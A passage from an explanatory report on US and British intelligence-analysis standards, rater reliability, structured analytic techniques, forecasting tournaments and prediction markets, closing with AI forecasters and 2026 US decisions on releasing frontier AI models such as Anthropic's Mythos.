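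> War between Israel and Syria is unlikely (20–45 per cent) in the next six months. In March we judged it very unlikely. We changed our view because satellite photographs show that Syria has moved artillery towards the border, and two officers whose past reports proved accurate say that local commanders no longer need permission from Damascus to fire. We assume that neither government wants war and that any war would start by accident. If Syria's leaders do want war, our estimate is too low. The artillery may instead be there for an annual exercise that ends in September, and we would lower our estimate if it then withdrew. Israel would have less than a day's warning. We have only moderate confidence in this judgement because we have no source close to Syria's leaders.

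The reader can now see how likely war is, what has changed and what would change the estimate again, and somebody could score the forecast after six months. But the estimate is now eight sentences long instead of one, and a busy principal may read only the first. The assumption about Syria's leaders could also be as wrong as the one about Iraq in 2002, because following the rules makes an assumption visible but doesn't ensure that it is right.

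The bands are also wide. If Obama had needed odds of better than 60 per cent to order the Abbottabad raid, he could not have known from a report calling bin Laden's presence "likely" whether the odds were high enough. A contributor to The Cipher Brief makes the opposite complaint, that the scale is too fine and cumbersome. He has sat through debates about whether something was likely or very likely, when he thinks the customer needed to know only that it was likely. He adds that much of the best intelligence work happens in a quick email or phone call, where analysts rarely consult the scale.

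### How ODNI enforces the standards

ODNI's division for Analytic Integrity and Standards grades a sample of each agency's finished reports. *Benchmarking Best Practices* (Bishop 2024), written for the agencies' own university, describes a four-point scale for each tradecraft rule. According to van Gelder (2019), who has criticised the scale, two raters grade each report and agree on a score, then a third checks it. The raters also write comments and enter the results in a database.

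The division publishes model reports every year and has handed out tens of thousands of laminated cards listing the standards. In 2022 Congress told the head of each agency to give analysts yearly training in the directive and to certify that they had completed it. These measures may improve future reports, but reports are graded only after they have gone to their readers, so grading cannot keep a bad report from reaching them.

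Complaints go to the analytic ombuds, a senior official in ODNI. The directive opened this route to analysts in other agencies, but they must first use their own agency's procedure unless they doubt that it will protect their identity. The ombuds can advise, arbitrate, recommend and start an inquiry, but cannot correct a report or discipline anyone.

The ombuds criticised both analysts and officials over their handling of intelligence on the 2020 election, but only two months after the vote. In January 2021 Barry Zulauf, who held the post, reported to the Senate that analysts working on Russia and on China had used different definitions of election interference. He said some China analysts had been reluctant to bring their work forward because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies. He also reported analysts' complaints that officials had delayed or altered work on Russia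 because they worried about how policymakers would react.

### Whether raters agree

A mark means little if another rater would have given a different one. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018) tested how closely raters agreed when using a slightly shortened version of ODNI's scale. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when marks differ almost entirely because the reports do, and near 0 when they differ mostly because the raters do. Researchers commonly call values below 0.40 poor, 0.60 to 0.74 good, and above 0.75 excellent.

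In the first experiment, 41 postgraduates in London marked 27 reports on made-up intelligence problems, with three raters for each report. They had about half an hour to study the scale. Agreement was only 0.29 when every rule had equal weight and zero when evidence and reasoning had more weight. In the second experiment, 36 other postgraduates first marked a practice report in groups of two or three and settled their differences. For the ten reports that had three raters, agreement rose to 0.61 with equal weights and 0.49 with unequal weights.

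The practice probably helped, but the experiment may exaggerate how much. Marcoci and his colleagues chose the 13 reports that had caused the most disagreement in the first round. Some of that disagreement was bound to be chance, and would have shrunk with any new raters. Members of each practice group then marked the same report, so they may have agreed because they had just picked up one another's habits. Ten reports is also a small sample, and the margin of error runs from below zero to 0.89.

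A larger experiment at the University of Melbourne gives more reliable numbers. Fifteen people who had marked essays before trained together, then spent four days marking the same 64 reports.

| Raters whose marks count | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One | 0.37 |
| Average of two | 0.50 |
| Average of three | 0.61 |
| Average of fifteen | 0.90 |

Dropping the rule about charts and pictures raised the reliability figure for three raters to 0.76. A single rater's mark is a very unreliable judgement of one report, so ODNI is right to use three people. But its raters talk to one another instead of averaging their marks, and they judge real reports on harder problems, so their figure could be higher or lower.

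The Melbourne raters complained that the scale rewarded box-ticking. A report could gain marks for putting evidence and assumptions under separate headings, even if the reasoning under each was weak. A writer who gave a probability and explained it badly could score lower than one who gave it without explanation. If ODNI's raters apply the scale the same way, analysts who want high scores have a reason to write less.

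### Whether reports improved

Thomas Fingar, who ran analysis at ODNI when it issued the directive, said that data on thousands of reports made it clear that "in aggregate, we're getting better". Bishop also reports steady improvement. Both rely on marks from the agencies' own evaluators. Those marks would rise if analysts reasoned better, but also if analysts learned what raters look for or if raters grew more lenient.

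Telling these apart would require comparing the marks with what later happened. Marcoci and colleagues found no such test. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who describe the whole system as a "massive institutional bet" that analysts who follow the right process will be more accurate. The Melbourne results give a small reason to doubt this, because marks for accurate judgements had little connection with marks for the other rules. However, the raters judged accuracy on made-up problems rather than against real events.

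Critics also argue that the standards were unnecessary because good analysts already followed them and the worst failures over Iraq were political. Before the invasion, an American official who had met Curveball warned the CIA about him. The deputy chief of its Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". The deputy chief already had the warning that a better description of the source would have provided, and thought it would make no difference.

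That is a strong argument against expecting too much of the standards, but a weak one against having them. Bishop notes that many of the critics generally agree with supporters that the standards are better than what came before. He says they raise the floor for analysis, if not the ceiling. This seems about right, since the rules mostly forbid faults that a careful analyst would avoid anyway. They also give analysts a text to point to when somebody wants a different answer.

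### The Venezuela assessment of 2025

Analysts needed such a text in 2025, when President Trump wanted to deport Venezuelans accused of belonging to the gang Tren de Aragua under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The act lets the government expel citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so his case depended on the claim that the government of Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro directed the gang.

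CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that in late January Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, asked for the agencies' joint view. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior officers who write on behalf of all the agencies, answered about a month later that the Maduro government did not control the gang. On 15 March Trump invoked the Act on the ground that it did. Five days later The New York Times reported the council's conclusion.

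On 24 March Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the council to "rethink" its assessment and produce a new one by the end of the week that reflected "basic common sense". On 3 April, as Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in The New York Times, he wrote to intelligence officials that "we need to do some rewriting" so that nobody could use the document "against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

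CSIS offers a charitable reading, that Kent wanted the council to take account of new interviews with detained migrants. This could explain the first request, since asking analysts to look again is normal, but not the second, in which Kent gave the political interests of two officials as the reason for the rewriting. Under the directive, analysts must not shape an assessment to suit "a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint".

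The National Intelligence Council's analysts added some context in their second memo, *Venezuela* (2025), dated 7 April, but kept their conclusion. They described a gang of loosely organised cells, some of which only borrowed its name, and noted that in 2023 the Venezuelan government had cleared the gang out of the prison where it began. They judged that the government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang "and is not directing" its operations in the United States. Most agencies thought reports to the contrary were not credible, because detained migrants had reasons to incriminate people. FBI analysts partly disagreed, as they thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate and used them as proxies abroad.

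The memo meets the standards well. It includes the FBI's dissent, half a page on why analysts disagreed about the sources, and a list of signs that would change their minds. Its wording is less careful. A reader can't tell whether "probably" applies to both halves of the main judgement or only the first. The analysts also called it "highly unlikely" that the gang coordinated large-scale migrant smuggling, a phrase in neither set of approved terms.

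The Freedom of the Press Foundation obtained the memo on 5 May and shared it with NPR (Michigan Public, 2025). An ODNI spokesperson then told the Washington Examiner (*Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim*) that the office "fully supports the assessment" that the gang was acting with the Maduro government's support. The council had concluded nearly the opposite, and readers could check this only because the memo was public.

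On 13 May Gabbard removed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who each had more than 25 years' experience in intelligence. According to AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025), her office said they had opposed Trump but gave no examples. Officials cited in Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges 'Biden holdovers' on National Intelligence Council* (2025) said whistleblowers had accused Collins of "deliberately undermining" the president's agenda. The complaints are not public. CSIS found the charge that the two had politicised intelligence "extremely difficult to believe". In July the Senate confirmed Kent as head of the National Counterterrorism Center.

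The analysts kept to the standards under pressure, which is good evidence that the standards can help people who want to do honest work. But the standards did not protect the council's leaders or change the policy. ODNI's marks and training are meant for analysts who slant their own reports, while here the pressure came from above. The ombuds can also look into pressure from above, but answers to one of the director's deputies. The Senate Intelligence Committee received Kent's emails on 21 May (Office of Senator Warner 2025), eight days after Gabbard removed the two officials. Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, argues that intelligence staff are learning from such firings and the loss of security clearances that they must stay silent to keep their jobs.

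### Offices cut and moved in 2025 and 2026

Gabbard also moved the council from the CIA's premises to ODNI's, as The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* reports. By June 2025, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), she was tightening her control over the council's assessments. In August she announced that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 per cent.

The cuts closed the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the council that wrote *Global Trends*, a forecast of the next two decades published every four years. Gabbard's office said that a draft of the next edition had broken analytic standards to push a political agenda. The draft is not public, so outsiders can't check whether this is true. A director can evidently cite rules against political bias as grounds for closing an office. Gabbard also planned to fold the agencies' university, where Bishop wrote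 his paper, into a Pentagon one.

In December 2025 Congress repealed the director's duty to brief it each year on ODNI's reviews of finished intelligence, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*. The briefing had replaced a required yearly report in 2019, and its repeal makes the evaluators' work harder to follow. ODNI must still review reports, and must now also survey intelligence staff each year about analytic objectivity. A separate duty to tell Congress how many analysts complained to the ombuds lasts until December 2027.

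ODNI had two more heads in 2026. In June Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, acting director. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, took the appointment as a sign that ODNI had a more political purpose and might no longer be competing to advise the president. By the autumn Jay Clayton was director. Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reports that he has inherited tense relations with the CIA and the White House, and that Trent Maul, who runs ODNI's analysis, has gained authority. The council depends on analysts lent by other agencies, and in November Intelligence Online reported that the CIA was reluctant to lend them.

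The same month, Banco and Landay (2026) reported for Reuters in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the sharing of intelligence on Iran and other threats had slowed and sometimes stopped, citing eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. An analyst can't base a report on all available sources, as the directive requires, if other agencies withhold theirs. The analyst's report might still score well, because raters may not know what is missing.

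### The British reforms

British intelligence was also wrong about Iraq, and in September 2002 the government published its case in a dossier. Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led a review that reported in July 2004. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which agrees assessments for ministers, had warned in its secret papers that the evidence was thin, but the review found that the dossier left out these warnings. The review also criticised the claim that Iraq could use some of its weapons within 45 minutes of an order, because neither the committee nor the dossier explained what kind of weapons were meant.

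The Butler review called for routine challenge in every assessment as well as occasional formal exercises. It also suggested making analysis a specialist career with its own head. The government created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis (now Assessment) in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The holder sets common standards and training for analysts across government. Britain did this without an equivalent of the 2004 Act, so a minister could change the arrangement without asking Parliament.

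The best-known of the British standards is the probability yardstick:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The British yardstick leaves gaps between its probability bands, while adjacent American bands share endpoints. An American analyst who puts a risk at exactly 80 per cent could call it either "likely" or "very likely", while a British analyst would call it "highly likely". But a British analyst whose estimate is 37 per cent has to round it up or down. Although the two countries share many reports, their terms do not match. A 42 per cent chance is "unlikely" under the American standard and a "realistic possibility" under the British one, so a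 minister who reads both could take them for different estimates.

Sir John Chilcot's public inquiry into the Iraq War found in July 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq "with a certainty that was not justified", and that people should have challenged the intelligence but did not. The Ministry of Defence responded with a handbook, *The Good Operation*, which contains a checklist for planning military action and advice on "reasonable challenge". The handbook advises staff of any rank to question a plan they think is flawed, and their seniors to invite them to.

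Reasonable challenge avoids the artificiality that troubled American managers in 1974, because people raise objections they actually hold. But it lets junior officials object without requiring anyone senior to answer. The Israeli soldier who warned about Hamas exercises spoke up, and her commanders did nothing. An office that reports to the head of the service, like the Dutch devil's advocate, can at least make sure that the head hears an objection.

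In September 2021 Dominic Raab, the foreign secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the government's central assessment had been that Kabul was unlikely to fall that year. The Taliban had taken the city on 15 August. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in three, which is high enough to justify preparing a large evacuation early. The assessment may have been reasonable even though the city fell. It is unclear from Raab's summary whether the analysts used the word in that sense, or whether ministers knew how large a risk it described.

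## Structured techniques and forecasting tournaments: which were tested and which were adopted

Directive 203 sets out what American analysts must include in a finished report, but not how they should reach a judgement. For that, most training programmes teach structured analytic techniques, such as analysis of competing hypotheses. These techniques spread after the intelligence failure over Iraq with very little testing, and the one that researchers have since tested most has not made analysts more accurate. The US government also paid for four years of forecasting tournaments, large experiments that showed how to improve forecasts, but its intelligence agencies made little use of the results.

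### A proposal to test methods first

Steven Rieber, then a scholar-in-residence at the CIA, and Neil Thomason, a philosopher of science at the University of Melbourne, had asked for tests at the start. They argued in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2005) that the reforms proposed after Iraq rested on experience and common sense, which are often wrong about what works. For decades doctors gave steroids to patients with head injuries to reduce swelling, but researchers who studied more than 10,000 patients found that the treatment apparently increased deaths. DARE, an American programme that sends police officers into schools to teach children about drugs, also seemed sensible, but trials with nearly 9,000 pupils found no significant effect on whether they smoked, drank or took drugs.

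Rieber and Thomason thought devil's advocacy might be a similar case. The Senate's report on Iraq and the president's commission both recommended it without mentioning the research on it, which was mixed. In experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, people who heard an appointed devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original opinion and did not consider other positions. The political scientist Alexander George had warned that devil's advocacy might leave officials with a comforting feeling that they had weighed every side. Rieber and Thomason added that permanent devil's advocates might mainly protect the agencies from criticism.

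Rieber and Thomason proposed a National Institute for Analytic Methods, modelled on the National Institutes of Health, which do medical research and fund more of it at universities. Researchers would try a method on students, refine it with former analysts who still had security clearances, and then test it on working analysts. They would also study how to persuade analysts to use the methods that worked, and how to explain judgements to policymakers. The institute would work closely with the agencies but be independent of them. Rieber and Thomason suggested a budget of 1 to 2 per cent of the health institutes', which would have been roughly $300 million to $600 million a year.

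The government did not create the institute, but soon afterwards it set up IARPA, which took on part of the job. Rieber later ran research programmes there. IARPA can fund experiments, but it cannot make an agency adopt a method that passes them.

### How often analysts use the techniques

Nobody in the agencies was counting how often analysts used structured techniques, so Artner, Girven and Bruce, three RAND researchers, tried to. For *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), they interviewed managers and methods specialists, held a focus group with analysts, and read 63 finished reports.

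| Reports | Number read | Openly used a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers from July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four subjects, 2013 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 63 | 18 |

Most of the 18 papers set out alternative scenarios. Others tested their main assumptions, listed warning signs or staged a Team A/Team B debate. None openly used analysis of competing hypotheses, although some analysts may have used it while preparing a paper.

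Artner and colleagues found that reports written without a structured technique usually predicted that things would go on as they were. Reports that used one covered more outcomes, separated assumptions from judgements more clearly and argued more openly. The two groups did about equally well on most other standards, and few reports in either described their sources consistently. The scenario papers rarely explained where the scenarios came from, and their warning signs were sometimes too general to observe. The reviewers also doubted that senior officials would have time for a paper that followed several possibilities without reaching a clear conclusion.

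A paper built around scenarios is almost certain to discuss more outcomes than other papers, so discussing more outcomes is weak evidence that the technique improved anyone's thinking. The reviewers knew which papers had used a technique, and they did not check any judgement against what later happened. They presented the review as a pilot to show how the agencies could run a bigger one. Artner said in 2022 that the agencies had not paid for a continuation.

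Their criticism of the agencies was better supported. No agency they studied routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or whether reports improved as a result. ODNI's evaluators graded reports without asking how the analysts had worked. Heuer himself had said in 2009 that no part of the intelligence community had the authority or money to test the techniques systematically.

For his dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one agency, and one in three said they never used the techniques. Analysts in the RAND interviews often complained that the techniques took too long, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. Analysts were more likely to use the techniques if they had more training in them or thought them valuable. The link with training was stronger, at 0.41 on a scale from 0 (no connection)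 to 1 (a perfect one). Training may not have caused the use, because analysts who like the techniques may seek out the courses. After a later survey at a fusion centre, an office where American agencies share intelligence with local police, Coulthart wrote that most analysts think the techniques are useful, "just not for them".

He also reviewed a sample from more than 2,000 studies and concluded that there was moderate to strong evidence for brainstorming, devil's advocacy and analysis of competing hypotheses. This was too generous to analysis of competing hypotheses, because the few experiments on it at that time were tiny or lacked a proper comparison group, and their results conflicted. His review also found that weighing evidence carefully seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against each explanation, which is the central idea of Heuer's method.

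### Experiments on competing hypotheses

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports an early test by MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the US government. The 24 participants included people with and without experience of intelligence analysis. The technique reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, only among those without experience. The experienced analysts had shown less of the bias to begin with, so the technique had less to correct.

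The most informative test on working analysts took place at a British intelligence organisation. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, randomly divided 50 analysts, most of them fairly new to the job, into two groups. One group had half a day's training in the technique and was told to use it. The other group worked however they liked and was trained afterwards.

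Everyone received the same invented case. Four tribes live in a region: the Acanda make up 5 per cent of the population, the Bango 20, the Conda 30 and the Dengo 45. The government has detained a man and knows twelve facts about him, such as which languages he speaks and whether he has a job. The analysts also knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe, and had to work out which tribe the man came from.

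The case gave exact percentages, so the right answer could be calculated by starting from the size of each tribe (the base rate) and adjusting for how well the twelve facts fit. The man is most likely a Conda, at 46 per cent, followed by Dengo at 31, Bango at 15 and Acanda at 8. The facts fit the Acanda about as well as the Conda, but a Conda is more likely because there are six times as many of them. Heuer's matrix does not include that information.

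| | Used the technique | Chose their own method |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took the size of the tribes into account | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Gave thought to which facts were most useful | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 whose working was clear |
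| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |

A quarter of analysts would have named the right tribe by guessing, so neither group did well. Analysts who used the technique made larger errors, but the difference could be due to chance. If it is not, a randomly chosen analyst who used the technique would do worse than a randomly chosen analyst who did not about 62 per cent of the time. Those who used the technique were much better at judging which facts were useful, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

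They did not follow the method closely either. Heuer instructs analysts to rank explanations by the evidence against them, but only 5 of the 25 did so. Most counted evidence both for and against, which is arguably more sensible, since evidence in favour is also informative. Only one scored the evidence consistently from one fact to the next.

Simple arithmetic helped more than the technique did. If an analyst gives the four tribes probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 per cent, which add up to 120, taking 5 points off each brings the total to 100. Corrections of this kind cut the analysts' average error by 35 per cent. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts cut it by 61 per cent, and most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people. Some of that gain is mechanical, because averaging reduces the error of random numbers too. But averaging the analysts' answers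 also improved the ranking of the tribes, which averaging random numbers did not do.

The problem was artificial, because real analysts never know exactly what share of a population speaks a language. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a neat problem is unlikely to work on a messy one. That isn't certain, because the technique was meant for cases where an analyst might overlook an explanation, and here the analysts were given all four. But the experiment shows that newly trained analysts can overlook something as basic as the size of each tribe.

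Other tests have been discouraging. One used the version of the technique that the Cabinet Office teaches to British analysts, with a case adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The technique had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one reads first or last. But the test was small and would have detected a medium-sized benefit less than half the time. In a larger experiment, 191 law students investigated a crime, and those trained in the technique judged the suspect's guilt much as the others did. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix.

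The layout may be part of the problem. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues gave 161 people at a British university the same evidence in different layouts. Those who saw the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns were less prone to confirmation bias, but Heuer's layout, with the evidence in rows, did not reduce it.

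In their *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), John Wilcox and David Mandel found six experiments and concluded that the technique as a whole had little or no benefit and might do harm, though some parts of it might help. They advised agencies not to require its use or teaching. Mandel had helped run some of these experiments, but researchers unconnected with him had obtained similar results.

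### Accuracy, transparency and insight

Welton Chang, Elissabeth Berdini, Mandel and the psychologist Philip Tetlock offered a more general explanation in 2018. They argued that most techniques treat a bias as an error in one direction, although it usually has an opposite. Telling analysts to doubt themselves helps overconfident analysts but harms underconfident ones. This is a real danger, since a study of Canadian strategic intelligence found that analysts' forecasts were too cautious and that making the probabilities more extreme improved the forecasts.

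Chang and his colleagues also argued that breaking a problem into many small judgements adds random error. An analyst with twelve facts and four explanations has to fill in 48 boxes, and may not mean the same thing by "inconsistent" in the first box as in the last. The British analysts' erratic scoring fits this argument.

Defenders answer that the techniques serve purposes other than accuracy. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that they let commanders see how an assessment was reached. Heuer recommended his method for controversial questions on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail". Artner and colleagues compared analysts to football scouts, who help a coach prepare for an opponent instead of predicting the score. Other defenders emphasise that a technique may lead an analyst to an idea that intuition would have missed.

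The British experiment weakens the argument that structured techniques make an analyst's reasoning transparent. Of the 25 analysts using the technique, 9 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix, so a commander who read one of those matrices would have misunderstood how the analyst reached the answer. The argument that the techniques help people think of new explanations is harder to dismiss, because most experiments gave people the possible explanations and so couldn't test this. Researchers could test it by using past cases in which the true explanation was an unlikely one and counting how many analysts listed it.

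A technique might also fail because it imposes a fixed order. In a web-based experiment, people reasoned without help, with a step-by-step technique, or with TRACE, a more flexible tool that supported their thinking without dictating the order. Those using TRACE reasoned best.

### The forecasting tournament

IARPA's tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015, tested how well people could forecast real events. The agency paid competing research teams to recruit forecasters and send in probabilities every day. The teams forecast about 500 questions over the four years, each with a deadline and an outcome that nobody could reasonably dispute. One of the first was whether the six-country talks on North Korea's nuclear programme would formally resume in 2011.

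The organisers used the Brier score, which averages the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose one forecaster gives 70 per cent to an event that happens and 30 per cent to one that doesn't. Both gaps are 0.3, both squares are 0.09, and the score is 0.09. A bolder forecaster gives 95 per cent to the first event and 60 per cent to the second. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.6, the squares are 0.0025 and 0.36, and the score is about 0.18. The bold forecaster did better on the first question but has twice the overall score, which is worse, because squaring makes a large error very costly. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. (The tournament used an older version of the formula that doubles all these numbers.)

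Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Saying 100 per cent to sound decisive would worsen the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50 per cent to be safe would worsen it to 0.25. Ordinary intelligence reports lack this incentive because a vague judgement is hard to prove wrong.

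The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers, few of whom had any connection with intelligence work. IARPA compared each team with the plain average of a group of ordinary forecasters. The project beat this benchmark by about 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams.

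Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions so they could tell which measures helped. About an hour of training in probability, including the use of base rates, improved accuracy by roughly 10 per cent. Putting people in online teams, where they could share information and question one another, improved it by about 23 per cent. There is no comparable evidence for structured techniques, because their defenders have rarely run randomised experiments.

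The project also grouped the best 2 per cent of each year's forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into their own teams, and they did even better the following year. If their success had been luck, most would have fallen back towards the average, but about 70 per cent kept their place from one year to the next. The special teams may not have caused the improvement, because the title itself may have made people work harder.

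The last gain came from how the project combined forecasts. Suppose three people give 80, 60 and 55 per cent, and the first has the best record. Counting that person's forecast twice gives an average of 69 per cent instead of 65. The project's formula then moved the result away from 50 per cent. For example, squaring the odds turns 69 per cent (about 2.2 to 1) into 83 per cent (4.8 to 1). The researchers used past questions to decide how far to move the forecast.

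Moving the average forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent makes sense if each forecaster knows something the others don't. If they have all read the same reports, as Obama's advisers mostly had before the Abbottabad raid, the adjustment only creates false confidence.

### Did amateurs beat analysts?

In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's top forecasters had done about 30 per cent better than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. People have repeated the claim since, often as proof that amateurs using the internet beat professional analysts.

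The public evidence compares the project's volunteers with analysts who traded on similar questions in a classified prediction market. Seth Goldstein and colleagues found that the project's best formula for combining volunteers' forecasts clearly beat the analysts' market. But when the volunteers traded in their own market, they did only about as well as the analysts. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the evidence in 2022, concluded that much of the gap came from the method of combining forecasts. A fair comparison would have applied the same formula to the analysts' forecasts.

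The analysts were also not the agencies' best team. They traded voluntarily alongside their ordinary work, while the project had chosen its top forecasters from thousands of people and given them feedback on every question. The questions also had to have public answers, which reduced the value of secrets. Secrets would have mattered more for a question such as whether bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound, on which the public would have had no evidence.

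Even so, the evidence supports the weaker claim that volunteers using public information did at least as well as cleared analysts on political questions with a clear deadline. A good formula considerably improved the volunteers' forecasts. This does not mean agencies could replace their analysts with volunteers, since somebody still has to notice which questions are worth asking.

### Prediction markets inside government

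The agencies' own market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020. Traders used play money to buy and sell contracts that paid a fixed amount if an event happened. A price of 30 points on a contract paying 100 corresponded to a forecast of 30 per cent. A trader who thought the chance was 50 per cent would buy, which pushed the price up.

In 2018, Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared a prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports and found the market more accurate. The reports seldom gave numerical probabilities, so Stastny and Lehner had readers estimate the probability each report implied. Mandel objected that this tested the readers as well as the reports, and that it was too soon to say which was better. His objection is sound, and it also shows why the agencies find it so hard to learn from their record, since a report's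 accuracy is hard to measure when it doesn't state a probability.

Despite these results, senior officials made little use of the market, and the agencies closed it. Laura Resnick Samotin, Jeffrey Friedman and Michael Horowitz interviewed people involved and mainly blamed bureaucratic obstacles. Such obstacles are unsurprising because analysts earn promotion by writing reports, so trading was an extra task that brought no reward. Prices appeared on a separate website, not in the President's Daily Brief or the estimates that senior officials read. Managers also had little reason to welcome a forecast that might contradict a report their office had just approved.

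A market price also comes without an explanation. A principal who learns that a coup is 30 per cent likely will want to know why, and what might make it less likely. Willmoore Kendall made much the same complaint about forecasts in 1949. The market could have published traders' reasons beside the price, but somebody would still have had to turn them into a paper. A market can also score only questions with clear answers, such as "Will the two governments sign an agreement by 30 June?", and these may be of no use to a principal who wants to know whether to trust a government.

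Britain began its own experiment in April 2020 with Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting website for officials. In its first year, about 1,300 forecasters from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts. The professional head of intelligence assessment, who is also responsible for the probability yardstick, ran it from the Cabinet Office. This put it in a better position than the American market, because the office that set the standards for analysts also scored the forecasts. The number of forecasts shows that officials were willing to take part, but not that ministers read the results.

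### AI forecasters

The work involved used to be a good reason not to forecast everything, since keeping hundreds of questions up to date takes many skilled people and most officials have other work. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read the news and produce a probability in minutes, so the question is whether their forecasts are good enough.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which models and people forecast events that have not yet happened. It avoids past events because a model's training data may cover them. In results published in October 2025, superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (0.101). Models had already outperformed members of the public who took the same test. The institute extended the trend and expected the best models to match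 superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028.

Specialised systems, which search for news and combine many forecasts from one or more models, also forecast nearly as well as the best people. In a summer 2025 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus, a system built by the British company Mantic came eighth among hundreds of entrants, most of them human. Models have improved a great deal since then. At the end of 2026, the best AI systems are most likely about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions with clear answers, and may be better.

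If so, the old objection about cost largely no longer applies. An official could ask for probabilities on fifty questions before a meeting and see how each had changed since the previous week. The obstacles that defeated the classified market would remain, because somebody would still have to choose the questions and put the answers in front of a principal. Ten answers from one model to the same question are also not independent, so pushing their average towards 0 or 100 per cent, as the Good Judgment Project did with its volunteers' forecasts, could make a shared mistake look nearly certain.

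## How the US government decided on frontier AI models in 2026

In 2026 senior American officials began deciding, one model at a time, whether companies could release frontier models. They made the most consequential of these decisions in about a day. No new law set out how they should decide, and most accounts of who persuaded whom come from unnamed people defending their own side. A few documents and one official's testimony to Congress are a firmer basis for judging how well the government reasoned.

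### An order postponed, then signed

The government's concern began in April, when Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine several into a working attack. As Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI*, Anthropic kept it from the public and gave it to twelve American technology and finance firms, then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

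Officials drafted an executive order under which companies could share new models with the government for up to 90 days before release. President Trump was to sign it on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump had spoken since the previous evening to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises him on AI. Meta and xAI build the kind of models the order was meant to cover, so Zuckerberg and Musk had a commercial interest in the outcome.

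According to press reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Sacks dropped his opposition once the period shrank from 90 days to 30. A useful paper for the president would have compared the two periods, covering how long thorough testing takes, which problems testers tend to find late, and how much ground Chinese developers might gain in the extra 60 days. If anyone wrote such a paper, it isn't public.

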